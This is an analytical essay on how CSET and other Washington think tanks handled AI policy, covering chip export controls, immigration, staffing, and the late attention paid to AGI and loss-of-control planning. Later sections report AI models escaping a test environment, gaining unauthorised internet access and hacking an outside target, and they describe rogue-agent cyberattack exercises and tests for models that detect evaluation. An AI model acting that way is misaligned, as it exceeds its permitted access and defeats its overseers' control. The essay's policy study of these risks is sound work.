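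Toner recalls that China's retaliation was mild at first. It became more serious as the dispute went on, and China restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which many American manufacturers depend on. CSET had acknowledged this risk in 2019, when Khan warned of retaliation and promised that CSET would study it further.

The controls have also failed to stop China from producing good models. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for CFR, had supported the policy in 2022 but began to doubt it after DeepSeek released an impressive model in early 2025. He estimated that China was three to six months behind, a gap that a country could make up by applying AI faster. McGuire replied that the controls would hurt more as each new generation of models needed more chips, and that Chinese companies complain about a shortage of computing power. Those complaints are fairly good evidence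 that the controls have had some effect, but whether they were worth imposing depends heavily on how valuable a short lead in AI turns out to be.

For someone worried mainly about losing control of AGI, it is also unclear whether an American lead helps. It could give American developers time to be careful, but a rival that feels shut out may be less willing to agree to limits. CSET's published work on chips did not weigh these possibilities against each other, and its near-term framing gave it no particular reason to.

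### Why immigration reform made so little progress

CSET's case on immigration was at least as well supported as its case on chips. It had found that most foreigners who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for years, and that long waits for permanent residence might drive them away. In 2019, Wiblin and Harris described immigration as the main policy area that advances in AI should affect. CSET's chip research also supported the case for immigration, because it had found that skilled engineers were the hardest thing for China to obtain. According to Khan and Flynn, SMIC's limited success had depended partly on hiring perhaps a thousand engineers away from Taiwan.

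Congress did not act on the main immigration proposals. In February 2022 the House passed the America COMPETES Act, which included an exemption close to what CSET had recommended. It would have exempted foreigners with doctorates in science and technology from the annual limits on permanent residence. Congress left this out of the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law that August. In October 2023 CNAS (2023) was still calling for "overdue immigration reform" to attract talent in fields such as data science.

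Government agencies made smaller changes that needed no new law, the kind Toner had hoped for in 2019. In January 2022 the Department of Homeland Security added 22 fields of study to the program that lets foreign graduates in science and technology work for up to three years after their degrees. In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden told agencies to make it easier for experts in the field to get visas. But an administration can reverse such measures or counteract them with others. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

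Universities and technology companies had asked for easier immigration long before CSET opened, so CSET probably deserves only a small part of the credit for even these changes. Its more original contribution was to argue that immigration strengthened national security. That argument may have persuaded some officials, but it did not change the law.

CSET gave officials detailed research on both chips and immigration in the same years. Good research had a large effect only where officials already wanted to act and had the power to, as they did on chips. Chip controls hurt China, and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The president could also impose the controls under existing law, which a former Commerce official said Chhabra's team had stretched as far as it would go. Lifting the limits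 on permanent residence, however, required a vote in Congress on one of the most divisive subjects in American politics.

Talk of AGI would probably not have changed this. It could have made foreign researchers seem more valuable, because losing a few hundred exceptional people matters more if they might build a decisive technology. It could equally have made officials more afraid of spies and led them to keep Chinese researchers out of American laboratories. Members of Congress who opposed immigration for other reasons could have ignored both arguments.

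### The people who went into government

Toner told ChinaTalk that when CSET opened, people were surprised that it wanted a whole organisation to work on emerging technology and security, and asked whether she meant about four people. Within two or three years, at least four people had moved from CSET to the White House.

| Person | Earlier work | Government post | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET, 2019–2021 | White House posts in technology and national security, 2021–2022 | Chief executive of RAND from 2022 |
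| Tarun Chhabra | CSET author on chip controls | National Security Council from 2021, rising to coordinator for technology and national security | Head of national security policy at Anthropic |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET author, including *The AI Triad* | White House from 2021, later special adviser on AI, until January 2025 | Returned to academic work |
| Saif Khan | CSET's main author on chips | Director for technology and national security at the National Security Council from April 2021 | |
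| Chris McGuire | Research lead at NSCAI | White House science office, then almost three years at the National Security Council | Council on Foreign Relations |

McGuire was a career civil servant who came from the commission, so CSET cannot take credit for him. Several of the others would probably have found senior jobs anyway. Matheny had already run an intelligence research agency, and a new administration that wanted to compete with China in technology would have looked for people like Chhabra. Open Philanthropy's money gave them a place to work out a detailed policy together before the change of government, much as Carter and his colleagues had done before Nunn and Lugar needed a bill. They started work quickly in 2021, which is good evidence that the funding made a substantial contribution.

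Officials could also get help from the colleagues who had stayed at CSET. Toner told ChinaTalk that when the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment in Chinese technology, CSET staff asked how it would enforce them and whether it had the information it needed.

Fellowships later placed more junior people, including the dozen or more whom Politico counted in 2023. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-wrote CSET's 2019 study of foreign AI graduates, co-founded the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows. Politico's count is a rough measure of how many people the fellowships placed, not of their effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing offices that had a fellow with similar offices that applied for one and did not get one.

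The staffing gains did not last well. Under the second Trump administration, the National Security Council lost much of its technical expertise and specialists left the Commerce Department, according to The Wire China. One former official compared the result to running nonproliferation policy "with no physicists". Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan and McGuire were all out of government by then. Matheny's move to RAND may have a more lasting effect, since RAND now has a large program on emerging technology and studies AGI openly.

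### Whether concern about AGI went with them

In March 2025, two months after leaving the White House, Buchanan discussed AGI with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* in the interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. He said he did not love the term, but he expected systems that would fit it within a few years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He also thought that these systems would bring great economic, military and intelligence advantages, and that American leadership in AI was therefore fundamental to national security.

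Buchanan, whose CSET guide had warned officials against both complacency and hype, was now saying that AGI was close. We can't tell from the interview whether he had believed this all along and kept it out of his reports. Between 2020 and 2025 he had seen ChatGPT appear, dealt with the companies building the most advanced models, and watched those models improve quickly. Many people with no connection to CSET changed their minds for the same reasons.

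Chhabra's and McGuire's recollections of 2021 and 2022 make it fairly likely that some officials were thinking about something close to AGI when they wrote the chip rules. McGuire spoke of the value of a model that could "think as well as humans", and said this had been the theory at the time. He had not worked at CSET, so the idea had evidently reached the White House by more than one route.

In 2025 Toner told ChinaTalk that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her team at CSET was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI was coming soon. This fits the other evidence that a few senior people took very advanced AI seriously, and some of them went into government, while most of the analysts who wrote the reports were thinking about other things.

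Transformer goes further, saying that worry about AGI partly drove the controls and that the people behind them had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office. The article criticizes the controls, and Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its primary funder, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the foundation's role in them. But the article infers motives from careers and later statements, and the boldest ideas it describes, such as a sudden leap to AGI that gives one country lasting dominance, spread among officials mainly after ChatGPT.

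The concern these officials describe is also only part of why Open Philanthropy funded CSET. When McGuire listed the reasons for acting, he mentioned military decisions, cyberattacks, economic benefits and the need to be as far ahead as possible. Buchanan likewise stressed American leadership. The 2022 controls were designed to preserve superiority, which Danzig had warned would not prevent accidents or loss of control. People can carry an idea into government even when their reports leave it out, but then nobody outside can examine it, and colleagues may take up only the part that suits them.

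Avoiding talk of AGI may not have been necessary for these careers. Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford before he ran an intelligence agency, founded CSET and joined the White House, so a known interest in the subject had not disqualified him. But he had unusually strong credentials, and a young analyst known in 2019 for predicting AGI might have had more trouble getting hired. Personnel records or interviews with the people who made the appointments could show whether anyone raised the subject.

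## What was missing when advanced AI reached the policy agenda

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments wanted to know how to test the newest models, what to require of the companies building them, what to do if people lost control of a model, and how countries could verify that others were keeping their promises. CSET had been at work for almost four years by then. Comparing what governments needed with what CSET and the other near-term programs had ready helps show what their framing had left out.

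### Tests and rules for the most capable models

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a detailed plan for testing. It proposed that developers test whether a new model could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including exploiting flaws in software, deceiving people, helping to build weapons and breaking out of the computer system containing the model. It recommended that developers release a model only with very strong safeguards if someone could misuse it to cause a catastrophe or if its own aims were bad.

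Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, whose research had started the Oxford governance group. Two other authors belonged to that group. The rest included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, the center had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. None of the authors came from CSET, CNAS or RAND.

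Shevlane and colleagues wrote that very few existing tests checked for dangers on this scale. They left out the risk of a model doing important work badly, because ordinary tests of accuracy and robustness were already suited to it. CSET had recommended such tests to NIST in 2019. CSET's groundwork was useful for systems not capable enough for their jobs, but governments now also needed tests for systems that might be too capable. One of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed was a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it, a problem that CSET's letter had not considered.

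In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it called frontier AI. It argued that these models needed their own rules because they can turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, developers may be unable to stop people from misusing them, and copies can spread quickly. The paper called for governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report their work, and enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. It suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, an amount that would have cost around $100 million in computing alone.

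Biden's executive order that October used the same number as its threshold for requiring companies to report on their models. The match shows that officials could use a proposal of this kind almost at once, though it does not prove where the White House got the figure.

The 24 authors again included people from GovAI, OpenAI and DeepMind. CNAS was better represented this time, because Tim Fist worked there and Markus Anderljung was affiliated with both CNAS and GovAI. None of the authors came from CSET, but they thanked Toner for her comments and cited two CSET studies, one from 2021 on language models and disinformation and one from 2022 on AI and cyberattacks. The near-term framing had evidently not stopped CSET from studying what people might do with more capable models.

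CSET published a guide to regulating frontier AI, by Toner and Fist, on 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed the order. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites it alongside Anderljung's paper as an overview of what regulators might require. CSET also still had access to officials. In September, a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats had heard from Murdick, CSET's director, and Jeff Alstott of RAND, according to the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Defenders of the early programs can fairly say that their division of labour worked, since ideas passed within months between the groups that had thought about advanced AI and those that had persuaded officials in Washington to listen to them.

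The first proposals came in large part from employees of the companies that governments were thinking of regulating. Both papers called for outside scrutiny of models, which a company trying to escape oversight would be unlikely to request, but a licensing system can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. In 2023, officials could find few detailed proposals from people with nothing to gain. An independent think tank that had studied the subject since 2020 could have offered one.

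The proposed exemption also partly supports the view that 2019 was too early to write rules. Anderljung and colleagues warned that developers could reach the frontier through better algorithms and data as well as more computing power, so a dangerous model might one day fall below the threshold. They wanted regulators to refine the definition over time. A threshold written in 2019 could have been useless by the time anyone needed it, since even one from 2023 might soon need revising.

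### Checking agreements and planning for loss of control

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023) described how governments could check that nobody was breaking agreed rules on training large models. Specialised chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. The developer would keep records detailed enough to prove to an inspector how it had trained that model. Governments would also monitor the chip supply so that nobody could collect enough untracked chips to evade the scheme. The system would not affect consumer devices and would keep developers' data and models private.

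Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, also co-wrote Anderljung's paper. Part of his scheme depends on governments knowing who makes advanced chips and where they go, and CSET had studied that supply chain in detail since 2019. CSET used its findings to argue for export controls, which one group of countries can impose on another without its consent. It could also have asked what inspections both sides might accept. More recently, CSET's *CyberAI* page describes a study of ways to verify the location of AI chips. The study is about enforcing export controls, but treaty inspectors would need much of the same technology.

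In 2023, governments seem to have had no usable plan for loss of control. Two years later, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risks "remain unaddressed". Experts did not agree on which abilities might lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Nobody had settled how serious an incident had to be to trigger an emergency response. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the US government had yet to develop robust contingency plans.

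As late as May 2026, Gruetzemacher complained in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that people had done extensive work on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do after it happens. The paper's framework uses automatic circuit breakers for accidents and progressively stronger measures for a system that works against its operators.

The Washington think tanks' avoidance of AGI doesn't fully explain this gap, because the groups that spoke openly about AGI had not filled it either. Someone who expects a runaway AI to win within hours has little reason to plan for the following week. But security think tanks are well suited to crisis planning. Their staff know which agency would take charge and whom to call in Beijing, and they can rehearse a crisis without knowing when or whether AGI will arrive. CSET had already written fictional AI accidents for its safety series. The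 near-term framing probably did the most harm here, because these think tanks had skills that the AGI-focused groups lacked.

| What governments needed | Early usable proposal | Where its authors worked | What the near-term programs had ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | May 2023 | DeepMind, GovAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Advice on testing reliability; studies of disinformation and cyberattacks |
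| Rules for frontier developers | July 2023 | GovAI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CNAS and others | Access to officials; a CSET guide in October 2023 |
| Ways to verify agreements | March 2023 | Harvard | Detailed knowledge of the chip supply chain |
| Plans for loss of control | None found from 2023 | RAND and others, from 2025 | Fictional accident scenarios |

### How Toner and CSET took up the subject

In 2019 Toner said that she did not consider general AI in her day job. In September 2024 she made it the subject of her testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Toner (2024) said that people in policy often treated AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while the scientists at leading companies were entirely serious about building it. Many thought they could do so within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. TIME later quoted her in an article that called AGI "an impending reality".

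She did not claim to know when smarter-than-human AI would arrive or how hard it would be to control. She also thought that arguments about the definition should not delay policy, because companies were spending billions of dollars on machines that could do more and more human work.

Many of her recommendations, including research on measuring AI, outside audits and more technical experts in government, would have fitted easily into a 2019 CSET report. Talking about AGI let her explain why they were urgent. It also let her tell senators that companies expected to build something extremely dangerous, yet some let launch dates decide how much safety work they did. She asked Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce quickly if AI advanced quickly, a request that makes little sense unless very capable AI is a real possibility.

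Toner's testimony does not show that she was wrong in 2019. She served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, and she said she learned there how fragile a company's internal guardrails are when money is at stake. The hearing was about insiders' views, and the other witnesses included former OpenAI and Google researchers (Hendrix, 2024, in *Transcript*). Toner also told the senators that she was speaking only for herself, so her testimony is weak evidence of what CSET as a whole thought.

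By 2025 Helen Toner was trying to discuss AGI without using the term. In an essay that appeared on the EA Forum as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, she wrote that "AGI" confuses people because experts use it so differently. She preferred "human-level AI", which sounds vaguer and so prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" She also thought both sides had sensible positions in the old argument over whether to start preparing for advanced AI that might be decades away.

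That autumn she told ChinaTalk that she liked the term "frontier AI". She was glad that RAND was studying AGI, but it was unclear to her "what, if anything, is there". Most of her staff at CSET did not expect AGI soon, and she did not plan for CSET to predict it by a particular year. But now that researchers had evidence to work with, she wanted CSET to consider the possibility that AGI or superintelligence would come soon enough to matter for policy. A lack of evidence is a good reason not to publish forecasts but a weaker reason not to study scenarios, and CSET's main project on the subject was largely about scenarios.

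In July 2025 CSET invited people from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits to a workshop on whether AI could take over the work of improving AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) presented the findings the following January. It begins with the computer scientist I. J. Good's 1964 prediction that smarter-than-human machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". CSET's remit, as Toner described it in 2019, would hardly have covered this subject.

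The participants disagreed about what would happen, and the report uses simple models to explain why. In one, AI does a growing share of the research and each improvement speeds up the next, so a 20 percent gain in productivity eventually becomes tenfold and then a hundredfold. In another, the gains run out early. A third uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast, and if AI's share were 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. Finally, people might keep discovering new kinds of necessary work that AI could not yet do.

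New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away evidence that favors the other. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one observer sees a lasting bottleneck and another sees poor software that somebody will soon fix.

Toner and colleagues made no strong policy recommendations, but workshop participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare now. It might happen secretly inside a company and come as a "major strategic surprise" to everyone else. Toner and colleagues suggested what to watch, such as the size of the tasks that companies give to AI and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. They also set out ways for governments to get this information, from informal requests to legal requirements.

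There was reason to worry about secrecy. Toner and colleagues found that frontier companies were already using new models in their own research, often before releasing them to the public. To learn how far this had gone, outsiders relied almost entirely on what the companies chose to disclose.

Others have already built on CSET's report. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined their case the next month. Saif Khan, formerly CSET's main author on chips, had helped to organise the workshop. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* names CSET's findings as one basis for its transparency proposals. TIME also consulted Toner that month,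 according to CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026), so the subject was by then part of her job.

### RAND's work on AGI

RAND moved sooner and used the term AGI openly, starting its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd treat AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a credible technical possibility. They write that assuming the opposite would risk leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt" if AGI arrived. Their argument does not depend on a forecast, and a think tank could have made it in 2019, though fewer people would have found the possibility credible.

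In March 2025, Mitre asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model equal to a million of the best programmers (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). Such a system might give one country a decisive weapon, or change the balance of power more gradually as armies adopted it. It might also teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons, or begin to act independently, and the race to build it might cause a conflict. He urged the government to have plans ready, including for loss of control.

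RAND also rehearses such crises in its Day After AGI exercises, in which players face an emergency and advise the president on how to respond (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In one version, run four times, rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought the government's existing capabilities would be inadequate, and they prioritized having a detailed response plan before any such crisis. Ten later exercises, with 119 participants, dealt with an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*).

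These exercises were possible before ChatGPT. A think tank could have run the one about rogue agents in 2019 and learned that the government needed a way to quickly identify who was behind an attack. Senior officials might have been less willing to take part then, but even a session with junior staff would have produced a written plan for others to improve.

The early programs' main funder changed its approach too. Shortly before the foundation took its new name, Berger and Oehlsen listed forecasting transformative AI and building "broad public awareness" of AI's risks among the work they found valuable. This departed from an earlier informal rule against pressing the subject on the public.

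### The case for still avoiding the word

Some analysts think policymakers should still leave AGI alone. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praises the White House for omitting the term from its AI Action Plan. The commentary calls AGI an arbitrary term that may matter to industry insiders but has little to do with how the country should develop and use AI. It also points out that alarming headlines about AGI bring AI companies more users and revenue.

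The term AGI is too loosely defined to support a workable law. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, describes how the definition shifted when Buchanan, the former White House adviser, discussed AGI with Ezra Klein. They began with systems that can do basically anything a person can do at a computer, scaled that back to "extraordinarily capable" systems, and ended with systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that calculators might qualify. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft would count any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

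The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects to talk of AGI mainly because it helps those companies. In its view, if AGI always seems about to arrive, investors have a reason to keep paying for data centres and governments have an excuse to ignore the harm that current systems do. The institute thinks warnings about extinction have the same effect, because they make flawed products sound all-powerful and encourage a race with China. People who feared AGI, though they disagree with the institute about almost everything else, had also worried in 2017 that drawing attention to it could be dangerous.

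These critics' claims about the technology have held up less well than their claims about the word. Salvaggio and the institute both cite a survey of 475 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The institute also endorses the view that AI cannot create and can only remix what people have made. Yet according to Fist and colleagues, the employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 believed that frontier companies were close to fully automating AI research. A sceptic can reply that employees may overrate their own companies' products, or that a system able to automate AI research would still not be AGI. But an official who stopped following the subject after reading the survey in 2025 would have been badly prepared for 2026.

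The advice to stop worrying is also out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked an outside target. Other authors at CNAS then published a commentary calling this a warning shot that Washington must not ignore. Their argument did not depend on whether the models counted as AGI.

The objection to the term "AGI" has held up better. Toner told ChinaTalk that AI's progress might stay "jagged", with systems very strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others. She expected people to rely heavily on the strengths over the next five to ten years, but to have to allow for the weaknesses. An official could not work out what to do about such a system just by asking whether it is AGI.

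Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 forum wanted to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, working alone for long periods or contributing to military decisions. This approach is more useful because a government can test for each of these abilities and decide in advance how it will respond.

An analyst in 2026 can therefore discuss the danger thoroughly without using the term "AGI". The early Washington programs could have done the same, since Karnofsky had offered them a different term in 2016. But they mostly left out the subject too, and objections to the term do little to justify that omission.

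### When the choice stopped being reasonable

In January 2019 CSET had good reasons to concentrate on existing technology and assign most of its staff to chips, skilled workers and China. It was new to Washington, the Pentagon's scientific advisers had recently dismissed fears about AGI, and no existing system resembled AGI. But having nobody work on AGI was harder to justify even then, because CSET's main funder thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. One or two researchers could have worked on emergency plans and ways to verify agreements without knowing how anyone would build such a system. Adding that work would have changed the plan only slightly, and leaving it out did not make the whole plan a mistake.

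The reasons for avoiding talk of AGI weakened over the next two years. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and CSET understood it well enough to explain it to officials. By late 2021 CSET had a reputation, secure funding and former colleagues in the White House, so a modest project on AGI would have risked little. This is easy to say after ChatGPT. In 2021, waiting for better evidence was a defensible choice for a director, and what came next still surprised many experts.

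Waiting is much harder to defend after 2022. CSET published a guide to frontier regulation within a year, but its report on AI that improves itself came out in January 2026, two years after RAND started a program on AGI. Internal records could help explain the delay. If managers rejected earlier staff proposals for such work because it would look strange in Washington, CSET kept to its old framing for too long. Toner's explanation about missing evidence would be more convincing if managers asked for proposals and nobody could think of a study worth doing.

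Delay matters most for emergency plans, because agencies need time to agree on them and practise them. Only six months before OpenAI disclosed its models' escape in July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the government still had no robust plans.
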